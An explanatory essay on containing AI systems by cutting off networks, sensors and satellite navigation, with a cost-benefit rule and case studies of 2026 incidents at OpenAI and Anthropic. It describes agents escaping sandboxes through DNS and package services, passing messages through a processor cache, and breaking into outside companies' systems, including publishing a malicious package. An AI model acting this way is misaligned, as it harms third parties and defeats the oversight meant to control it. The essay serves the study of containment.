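# Cutting AI Systems Off from Networks, Sensors and Satellite Navigation: Whether It Contains Them and What It Costs the Operator

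## What an AI system receives from outside, and when cutting it off could contain it

Cutting off an AI system means stopping the signals that reach it from outside, such as internet traffic, radio commands, camera images and satellite positions. The operator is whoever runs the system, or the infrastructure it depends on, and decides whether to cut it off. Operators can also replace the signals with false or simulated ones. Their aim is containment, which means keeping the system from causing harm outside the limits they have set, whether or not it keeps running. Usually they want it to keep running, since otherwise they could just switch it off.

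In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. In July it had disclosed that agents it was testing (models that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and code) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) describes the replacement, a stored copy of web content that OpenAI calls an "offline world". A model limited to this copy loses a source of fresh information and the means to log in to someone else's server or post on someone else's website, but it otherwise computes as before.

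A small camera drone flown with a handheld controller holds its place in the air using satellite navigation, which provides positioning and timing from satellite signals. GPS is the best-known such system. If someone on the ground jams the signal, drowning it in noise so that the receiver cannot use it, the drone's motors, camera and radio link still work. Many drones then keep their height by air pressure and drift with the wind until the pilot corrects them, while others hold still by tracking the ground through a downward camera. Cutting the internet reduced what the model could do to other people, whereas jamming GPS only deprived the drone of information and may have made it more dangerous for a while.

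### What comes in, and what goes out by the same route

Most of what an AI system receives is of four kinds. Network data, such as web pages, files and replies from other programs, arrive over a computer network. Commands come from a person or another machine, often by radio. Sensor readings come from the system's own instruments, such as cameras, microphones, radar and pressure gauges. Position and time come mostly from satellites, and telephone networks and power grids set their clocks by the same signals. These kinds overlap. For example, a language model receives both commands and data as text, so a web page it reads may contain a sentence that works as a command.

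A network link also carries traffic outward, and this outgoing traffic caused most of the trouble in the incidents of 2026. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents found freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and then posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that another group of agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Cutting the link would have stopped both the reading and the posting.

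Unlike a network connection, a camera or GPS receiver only takes signals in, so covering the lens or jamming the receiver denies the system information but does not disable its motors, arms or transmitters. An operator planning a cut therefore has to know whether the feared harm would travel out through the link or depends on what comes in. If only one direction is a concern, the operator can install a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. A diode could deliver web pages to a model that has no way to request them, or let monitoring records out while blocking all incoming data.

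Information can enter or leave an AI system by routes other than cables. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) asked what a container would need for testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant a system at or above human level. They wrote that, besides preventing internet access, the container should stop the system from signalling through radio interference, reading deleted files in a disk's free space, and storing information that survives from one test to the next.

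### Severing, filtering, spoofing and switching off

Severing stops an external signal from reaching the system at all, whether the operator unplugs a cable, blocks the traffic, jams a frequency or covers a sensor. How far the operator can trust the result depends on the method. An air gap means that a computer has no network connection to the outside. A software rule that blocks all traffic may have the same effect for months, but the cable is still there, and one mistake in the rule reopens the connection.

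Most AI laboratories work with a sandbox, a restricted computing environment where software runs apart from other systems. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for a "bounded, instrumented assurance environment" built around an experiment, on the grounds that isolation supports only one of the claims testers need to make. Tests of a contained system can still produce unreliable measurements.

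Filtering lets some signals through, usually by means of an allowlist, a list of the sites, devices or addresses that stay reachable when everything else is blocked. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends running each of an agent's tools with a restricted view of the files, bounded network access and no passwords unless someone has explicitly granted them. It also cautions that this protects only if every relevant effect passes through the filter, and that one tool with an unrestricted command line undoes the protection. One way to address this is to filter at a point that the traffic has to pass through. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use a browser, which checks network requests instead of individual clicks because anything that changes a website must eventually reach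 the site's server as a request.

Filtering adds little enough overhead for daily use. The same survey covers IsolateGPT, which keeps the third-party components of an AI system apart and lets them interact only through defined channels. This added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries its developers tested. However, the operator must decide whether to trust each address on the list. An operator might reasonably let an agent read a public wiki, for example, but strangers can add text to it.

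Spoofing feeds a system false signals that it takes for real ones. For example, a transmitter can imitate navigation satellites and give a drone a wrong position. Network defenders do something similar to human intruders. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in 2012 by the US standards agency NIST, notes that some organisations redirect attackers into a sandbox to watch them and gather evidence. The guide advises consulting the legal department first, and calls it dangerous to let a known compromise continue just to watch the attacker, who may move on to other systems. OpenAI's offline world is a borderline case, because a copy replaces the live signal but does not deceive a model that can tell it is using a copy.

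Switching the system off ends its processing, so in principle no other cutoff is needed. Babcock and colleagues warned against assuming this will always work, because a system that understands its situation might find ways around it. Shutdown can also go wrong for more ordinary reasons. In September 2026 an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and did not halt automatically as expected. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

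### Five conditions for a cut to contain

A cut keeps a system within limits only if all of the following hold:

1. The system needs the input to do the harm.
2. It has no substitute for the input.
3. The cut is complete.
4. Its fallback behaviour is safe. Fallback behaviour is what the builders made the system do when an input disappears, such as stop, return or carry on.
5. The operator can bear his own loss.

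AI systems can do harm without anything from outside more often than one might expect. Babcock and colleagues observed that an air gap does not protect the integrity of the test data or the test hardware. Suppose a model on an isolated machine alters the logs of its own safety tests. Even though the air gap holds, the developers conclude from the logs that the model is safe and connect it to the internet themselves. Babcock and colleagues were reasoning about a hypothetical system, but any system that can write to its logs could do this, which is why they wanted log files kept out of the system's direct control.

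There is evidence from real systems that AI agents can find substitutes for blocked channels. OpenAI restricts which of its agents may communicate with one another, and it set teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its own defences. Engadget reports that they found a way to pass messages through a processor's cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data. One agent changes what the cache holds and another times how long a piece of data takes to load, with a fast load standing for one symbol and a slow load for another. Nobody had thought to close this channel because it wasn't built for communication. The agents had been told to search, so the finding is evidence of what they can do on instruction but only weak evidence of what they would do unprompted. The channel also ran between agents inside the restricted environment. OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String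 Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, adds that the teams found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors.

The most familiar failure is an incomplete cut. The OpenAI run of September 2026 was supposed to have no live internet access, and a proxy blocked the agent's direct request to a public chatbot. But the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could still reach the public internet. The agent used it to send questions to the chatbot and got at least one answer. OpenAI had relied on the cut in its formal argument for safety. That argument, as quoted by Press Trust of India, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

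Even an air gap can be incomplete in this sense, and an inspection may miss it. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) describes this as a counting error. An inspector who confirms that a machine has no connection has correctly counted the links that exist at that moment. But the defender has to block every channel by which people ever carry data in, such as a memory stick, and any machine that receives data has at least one. Facilities with air gaps therefore control storage media as well as cables.

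NIST's 2012 guide gives the standard example of an unsafe fallback. A malicious program on an infected computer contacts another machine at regular intervals. When the response team disconnects the computer to contain the infection, the next contact fails and the program overwrites or encrypts everything on the disk. A human intruder wrote the program and no AI is involved, which if anything strengthens the example, since a timer and one rule are enough to make disconnection trigger the damage. For vehicles, a safe fallback depends on location as well as software. Stopping is a sensible response to a lost signal in a car park but a poor one on a railway crossing.

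An operator can most easily overlook his own loss when he and the system depend on the same signal. If his monitoring runs over the network he unplugs, he loses it when he most needs it. If he jams satellite navigation, his own vehicles lose it too. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. OpenAI says it restored a more limited and secure path for code execution "fairly quickly", reviewed the other workloads one at a time, and incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research" in meeting the new standards.

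A full air gap would cost more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said it would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world and questioned whether the extra security would justify the expense, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* (2026). Babcock and colleagues had sorted containment methods by how much they burden developers. Light methods take about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably reduce performance or ease of development, and heavy ones severely hinder the work. Their example of a heavy method was to let a system answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They thought this would be effective but would leave the developers with a system hardly worth having.

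### When a cut is worth its cost

The five conditions rarely hold completely, so the operator has to weigh a partial benefit against a certain cost. Let *p* be the chance that the system causes the harm during the period in question, *H* the size of the harm in money, and *e* the share of the expected harm that the cut prevents. Let *c* be the hourly cost of the cut, *t* its duration in hours, and *r* the cost of restarting afterwards.

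If the operator does nothing, the harm he should expect is *p* × *H*. If he cuts, he should expect *p* × (1 − *e*) × *H*, and he also pays *c* × *t* + *r*. Cutting is the better choice when the total with the cut is smaller than the harm without it. Subtracting the common terms leaves the rule:

***p* × *e* × *H* > *c* × *t* + *r***

*e* depends on how much the system needs the input, what substitutes it has, how complete the cut is, and what the system falls back on once cut off. The fallback can make *e* negative, as with NIST's disk-wiping program, which does its damage because of the cut. A cut with a negative *e* is not worth making, however little the operator loses by it. The right-hand side is the operator's own loss.

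The following numbers are invented. A company runs an agent that holds passwords to its customers' servers, and the agent has begun to behave oddly. The company puts the chance of a serious break-in over the next 24 hours at 2% and the damage at $50 million. Disconnecting the agent from the network for those 24 hours would cost $20,000 an hour in lost work, and restarting everything would cost $100,000. The company estimates that disconnecting it would prevent 90% of the expected harm if the network is its only outside connection. If the agent can also use a mobile-phone modem that a contractor left in the server cabinet, disconnecting it from the network would prevent perhaps 30%.

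| Invented figures | No substitute link | Mobile modem available |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm prevented (*e*) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Expected harm prevented (*p* × *e* × *H*) | $900,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of the cut (*c* × *t* + *r*) | $580,000 | $580,000 |
| Cut? | Yes | No |

The agent is just as dangerous in the right-hand column, but the company gets less protection for the same money. Once *e* falls below 0.58, the answer changes, and the company should find the modem or switch the agent off.

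The right duration is hard to calculate because *p* may depend on *t*. Suppose the danger is a single attack already under way, which even a short cut would foil. Then *p* stays at 2% however long the cut lasts, and cutting is worthwhile if it lasts less than 40 hours without a modem, or less than 10 hours with one. Suppose instead that the danger is steady, at 2% for every day the agent stays connected. Without the modem, each hour of disconnection prevents $37,500 of expected harm and costs $20,000, so the cut has to last about six hours to recover the cost of the restart, and longer cuts are better after that. With the modem, each hour prevents only $12,500 of expected harm and still costs $20,000, so no cut is worthwhile, however long it lasts. An operator who has not decided which kind of danger he faces could therefore choose a short cut when a long one would be better, or the reverse.

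NIST's 2012 guide lists criteria for choosing a containment strategy that correspond closely to these letters: potential damage, effectiveness, loss of service, resources required, and duration. It also lists the need to preserve evidence, which has no letter in the rule. A team that disconnects a system at once may never learn what the system was doing. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), which replaced the guide, describes an unavoidable trade-off between observing an attacker and returning quickly to normal operations.

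The rule also depends on whose losses go into *c*. Collateral loss is harm that a cut does to the operator's other systems or to bystanders, and bystanders' losses do not appear in the operator's accounts. If he counts only his own costs, he will cut too readily whenever other people use the same signal. He will be too reluctant to cut if most of *H* would fall on strangers and he leaves that out.

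Some writers on safety would keep very large harms out of such a calculation. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers should have to argue that the chance of a catastrophe, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, is below a fixed threshold, for example 0.1%, with lower thresholds for worse outcomes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system has a 0.2% chance of causing $5 billion in harm, and that cutting it off would cost $12 million and prevent 90% of the expected harm. Under the rule, the operator would leave the system connected, because cutting it off would prevent only $9 million in expected harm. Under the threshold, the operator would have to act whatever the remedy cost, because 0.2% is too high. The threshold seems the better guide where the harm would be irreversible or would fall on people who never agreed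 to the risk, though it doesn't help in choosing among remedies that all satisfy it.

Either way, the operator needs an accurate figure for *e*, the number he is most likely to get wrong. OpenAI's safety argument before September 2026 in effect set it close to 1. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing such a figure by assuming that the system will pursue its best available strategy, having a red team (people or programs that play the attacker) list the strategies, and showing that none succeeds against the controls in place. They concede that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy. OpenAI adopted a version of this method after the September escape, using its own most capable models as the attackers.

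## OpenAI takes its model training off the internet, 2026

OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models offline after models it had meant to keep off the internet got onto it in July 2026 and again in September. Each time, OpenAI stopped part of its work and rebuilt the barrier, so there are now three versions to compare.

### From the July breach to the October restart

Both failures arose from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. When OpenAI trains agents this way, it runs their programs in sandboxes and turns off internet access for many tasks.

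OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July breach to May, when the company was training several research models that it never intended to release. Many of their sandboxes had no internet access but could reach an internal software package service that did. By late May, agents had found weaknesses in the service that gave them internet access and a place to leave messages for one another.

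An internal team noticed some of this at the time. But the managers who handled the service's crash in early July did not realize that agents had been using it to communicate. Their staff closed one weakness, rebuilt the service and let the work resume, and by July 8 agents were online again.

The agents were now taking a test of how well they could break into software. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards in its public products so it could measure what the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that got stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems. They took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, copied a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials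 for Hugging Face's messaging platform.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day, and the company announced the link publicly on July 21. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". The day before its announcement, OpenAI had described another case, in which an unreleased model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

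OpenAI described its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It now required stronger sandboxes for any program a model had written, and it had arranged its network so that one compromised program or service would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI was also being cautious because it had concluded on August 7 that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's rules class as critical.

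The second failure came on September 20, in a run that already used the offline world. The agent had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the agent began trying other ways to search after its search tool returned irrelevant results. It reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. Doan, in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*, counts at least 20 queries, including one for the capital of France.

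Nobody has reported any damage from those queries, but OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also said it would never resume training the model involved, although the grader had correctly penalised what the agent did. On September 28, while the pause was still in effect, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). OpenAI described a full safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards.

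Training resumed on October 1, so the policy OpenAI published on October 23 described arrangements already in force. On November 18, the company published a broader account of how it handles models from training to release.

### The layers, and a stored copy of the web

OpenAI now puts several barriers between a model in training and the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the November account, lists sandboxes with limited permissions, virtual machines, and boundaries around the network and cloud systems, with monitoring alongside all of them.

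When an agent runs a program it has written, the sandbox restricts which files the program can open and which other programs it can talk to. If the program breaks out of the sandbox, it should still be inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. If it also escapes the virtual machine, it reaches a real computer in OpenAI's data centre, where the network perimeter should still block its traffic from leaving. After the September incident, OpenAI added a second, independent block on the route the agent had used, so that either block alone should be enough.

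The offline world sits inside these barriers. An agent's searches return matches from an index of saved pages. When the agent opens a page, it receives the saved copy, and nothing it does there reaches the real site. Agents also get browsers, coding tools and applications to practise with.

A stored copy cannot contain everything, which is a security problem as well as an inconvenience. In July and September, the agents went outside the limits of the task after failing to find an answer within them. A bigger copy would make that rarer. OpenAI is also rewarding models that correctly report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop. These rewards seem at least as important as the size of the copy, since some tasks will always be impossible, by accident or design.

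Monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text, often a word or part of one). If they find something suspicious, they pass it to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any reasoning it has written down, and the events leading up to them. The investigators check for problems such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat the safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams.

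The September run exposed a weakness in the next step, stopping the model. OpenAI has since built Control Room, which its *Safety* news page lists under November 9. Once someone gives the order, Control Room stops a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds. IT之家 reports that the control is built into the systems that run the models, so it no longer depends on each research team building a working shutdown into its own experiment. Work also halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the November account.

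### What stayed connected

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reduced the number of connections through which a model might get out but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, so its training systems are not air-gapped. Metrics are ongoing measurements, such as hardware performance, logs are records of what programs did, and authentication verifies the identity of a person or program. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* adds that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections.

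If OpenAI removed every connection, it could be unable to monitor the training run unless it also moved the people and monitoring tools inside the barrier.

A data diode would solve only part of this. It could send logs out and let nothing back in, but authentication usually requires a reply. It would also leave outbound traffic open, which is where OpenAI fears harm. It would help mainly because an agent that receives no replies would find it much harder to break into a distant server.

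People outside OpenAI often asked why it didn't just unplug the models. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, writing on X in September, saw such comments as a sign of how far public expectations had drifted from the reality of training frontier models. The engineer thought sandboxing was harder than it sounds but still tractable. Physically separating the data centres would go well beyond anything OpenAI has adopted, and Steven Adler doubted it would be worth the cost.

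The internet cut also applies to only part of a model's life cycle. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides that cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and assigns sandbox containment to the research stage. During internal deployment, employees can give the model wider internet access, as well as access to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at this stage and says it relies more on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), on blocking safeguards and on live monitoring.

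OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not yet have finished its safety training. Its behaviour is least predictable at that stage, so a barrier is most useful then. But a model can move from an offline environment to a live connection before any customer has used it.

### Whether the cut held

The cut in force before July failed completely, and OpenAI was slow to realise it. Agents first got unauthorised internet access on May 26, but the alert that led to a full investigation came nearly eight weeks later, on July 19. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

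Detection was far faster in September. According to Mediafax's Romanian report, *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, monitoring flagged the agent about 15 minutes after it reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The automatic stop did not work, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours, so the agent had an open route for roughly two and three-quarter hours in total.

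OpenAI had written a rule for the most serious alerts a month earlier. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert fell into that class, the run went on about five times as long as the rule allowed. So the sensors had improved a great deal since July, but the response to them had not kept up. Control Room directly addresses the slow response, though its 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives.

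OpenAI also found that other agents had reached outside services by the same general route as on September 20, and that the monitoring had rated some of these cases as less serious than it should have. In some of them, the monitoring had treated the agent's failure to get the information it was after as a sign that its attempt to get out had failed, even though requests had gone out. This was a serious mistake because the barrier is mainly meant to protect other people's systems, and an outgoing request can do damage whether or not a useful answer comes back.

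Most of what is known about the third version comes from OpenAI's own attempts to break it. The company had teams of agents, running on models that included the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber, use hundreds of billions of tokens trying to get past its barriers and onto the internet. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that had stayed connected, which gave them what OpenAI called "limited forms of internet access". They also broke out of virtual machines. OpenAI repaired the flaws they found, tightened the network restrictions and contributed fixes to the Linux kernel and several other widely used open-source projects.

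The result is partly reassuring, because the search was large, the attackers were among the most capable available, and OpenAI published findings that embarrassed it. But OpenAI had already strengthened the barrier after July, and the search still found holes nearly everywhere that a connection remained. Only further searching can show whether the repaired barrier has more.

OpenAI's claim for the current version is also limited. It said publicly in October that the agents found no route they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, which leaves open routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice. Its goal of always being able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet" also leaves some room, since sending a few bytes through a logging service is not arbitrary access. In practice, the system relies on the barrier to make escapes rare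 and on the monitors and the automatic stop to deal with the rest.

How well that works depends on numbers that OpenAI has not published. Suppose, with invented figures, that one attempt in 100,000 gets past the barrier and that a training run includes two million attempts, so 20 get out. If the monitors catch 99% of them, about one escape will go unnoticed every five runs on average. A failure rate that would be excellent for an office network may be poor for a system that makes millions of attempts, particularly if training rewards the successful ones. This had happened in one run before July. OpenAI found that the agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed network settings, and that training then reinforced this behavior.

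Using one's best models as the attackers has a further limitation. The next model is the one that most needs containing, and it may be better at escaping than any model available to test the barrier. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get around the security, but concedes that stronger models may discover weaknesses nobody knows about. Continuous red-teaming shortens the period in which a new model is ahead of the tests but does not eliminate it.

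Outsiders can check some of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, investigated how the models behaved in the July incident and published their own report. In November OpenAI gave four organisations longer-term access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It says the other three will examine whether models work covertly against their developers, how models behave during training, and gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. None of these assignments tests the network barrier itself, so the public still has to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

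Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked in September whether OpenAI would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this" and restart as soon as possible. The second block, a short list of permitted address lookups, and the red-team campaign are more than a superficial fix. But if the root cause is that agents under pressure to finish a task look for a way out, it lies in the training, and OpenAI could hardly have resolved it in the days before October 1.

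### What the cut cost

OpenAI has given no total in money, and the costs it has disclosed are mostly interruptions.

The August pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as a pause in some aspects of training, and smaller runs continued. Separately, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from the smaller ones, and that run had not started by August 26. Many other workloads for Astra and for cybersecurity models also stood idle until engineers could move them to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, which limited how much the freeze delayed work meant to make models safer.

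The September pause was shorter, at 11 days by IT之家's count, but broader, stopping training, evaluation and all tool use for the most capable models. Together the two pauses totaled 25 days within about ten weeks. OpenAI also abandoned the model from the September run, losing the computing that had gone into it.

Protecting research also took up engineers' time well outside the research division. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and put the engineers to work on securing its systems instead of building products.

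The main recurring cost that OpenAI has named is computing power for red-teaming. It has reserved "substantial compute" so that agents can attack the barrier continuously, and it now uses the results to help decide whether training may proceed. The tokens may be cheap compared with the delays. At an assumed price of $10 per million, 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million. The engineering needed to fix everything the agents find probably costs more.

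OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, with wide variation between workloads. This overhead does not result from isolation, because a laboratory that left its models online would need the monitoring at least as much. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, including in work outside training.

The delays also put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the setback from the September pause as a reason for common standards. A company that wants its rivals to accept the same restrictions has an interest in stressing how much those restrictions set it back. The disadvantage is still plausible,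 because a laboratory that stops for 11 days loses ground to any rival that doesn't, unless that rival has its own reasons to slow down.

But people who had no part in the decision also suffered losses. OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations, including the Australian government, about agents that got around security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. On June 18 an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal and opened some private files, though Australian officials said that no individual's personal data was involved. OpenAI identified the incident on August 11 and told the government on September 10. In November California sued the company, and its attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

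The Australian case helps explain why OpenAI removed live internet access instead of just strengthening its sandboxes. An agent looking for public spending figures presumably had permission to browse, in which case no barrier had to fail. Some of the other agents used passwords that people had left exposed, or got past paywalls. Better sandboxes would not have prevented this kind of harm, which an agent can do with the access it already has.

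OpenAI's actions also fit the rule for weighing a cut. Most of the cost came from stopping and rebuilding, and OpenAI had already incurred it by October. Staying offline costs comparatively little per hour, while the full danger returns whenever the connection is restored, so one long cut is better value than a series of short ones.

### Whether training needs the live internet

OpenAI says that training and "most evaluation" do not need live internet access. In its November account, it also says the Hugging Face incident showed that sandboxing alone cannot be relied on to contain highly capable models. These statements are compatible, but together they raise the question of how much the offline policy is meant to accomplish.

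There is reasonable evidence that models can be trained without the live web. OpenAI resumed frontier training offline on October 1 and planned to continue that way, which it would have been reluctant to do if the models were learning much less. A browsing agent can practise most of the skills it needs on saved pages, such as choosing search terms, judging sources and navigating unfamiliar sites. Anthropic has also turned off live web access for its internal evaluations.

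But "unnecessary" probably means "worth less than the risk". IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI considers internet connectivity useful for teaching models to browse and to use web services. The company intends to keep the restriction only until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", which suggests that it still sees value in the live web. Some of OpenAI's models power agents such as Dots, which browse websites and use apps on a person's behalf. Real websites change between visits, require logins, and sometimes contain text written to mislead an agent. A stored copy can reproduce some of this but will tend to be out of date.

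The statement about sandboxing has the stronger evidence, because the failures of July and September both support it. Other safeguards can also help. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting the same kind of hacking task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, safeguards that were absent in July.

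Even after a hundredfold reduction, some attempts remain, and a barrier is there to stop them. Each safeguard makes up for a weakness in the other. Going offline also prevents the misuse of permitted access, for as long as it lasts. But it can't show how a model will behave with live internet access, which OpenAI's models later get, first from employees and then from customers, because a model working offline has few chances to misbehave on a real website.

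OpenAI could collect that evidence gradually, for example by opening a few live sites to a closely monitored model and watching for the behaviour that caused trouble in June and July. Engadget noted in October that the company had not said what improvements would be enough to reopen the connection. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would be going back online because its safeguards had improved or because of pressure from competitors.

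## Anthropic's tests and the effect of telling a model it is offline

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search the records of its own security tests for signs that a model had reached the internet. It found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that should have been offline. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to find a weakness in a barrier, as OpenAI's agents had. The prompt (the written instructions at the start of each test) said that there was no connection.

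### Four break-ins

All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, a common way of measuring hacking skill. The model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Irregular, an outside testing partner, built all four exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies left the internet reachable. The models ran without the filters that normally stop customers from using Claude for hacking, because Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do.

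In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. The model tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the quit command from working. The model eventually found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, read a password in a file there and used it to gain administrator access.

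Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking a fictional company without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead, downloading user records and deleting an account. The same mix-up happened in four runs. An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched neighbouring addresses, broke into one outside system, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

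The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. A document in the exercise mentioned that someone at the target regularly installed a certain Python package, which did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository where most Python software is published. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to register, so it tried to get a phone number to set one up and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually used a free disposable email service. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but by then fifteen outside systems, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages, had installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's live database.

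In three of the four incidents, the model looked outside its limits after failing to finish the exercise within them. OpenAI's agents had done the same. An impossible task seems to test a barrier more than a difficult one does.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened "had the environments been isolated from the internet as intended". That is hard to dispute for these four cases, since each break-in required a route to a third party's machine and none of the models had to defeat a barrier to find one. But Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody was checking that the environment was sealed, so one configuration error was enough to leave it open to the internet.

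### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and identified the first three incidents the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to get online. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, had ended in a break-in. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its transcripts (the full records of what a model wrote and did) after a test, and a sample would probably have missed something so rare. A 1% sample, for example, would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs.

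The review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent missed a group of tests that had also been online. Staff found these tests, which included the January incident, in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

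When Anthropic published its first report, it had made contact with two of the three outside organisations it then knew were victims, and they had not detected the intrusion either.

### Simulation as spoofing

A capture-the-flag exercise is a mild form of spoofing. The operator invents a company, with its own documents, passwords and employees, so that the model will act as it would against a real one. Like OpenAI's offline world, the exercise is a substitute for the real thing. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that the company was not real, whereas a drone gets no warning that its satellite signals are false.

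The incidents were the reverse of spoofing, in which a system takes false signals for genuine ones. The models received genuine signals from the internet, and two of them took these for fakes. The only false signal that mattered was one sentence in the prompt, which Anthropic believed was true when it wrote it.

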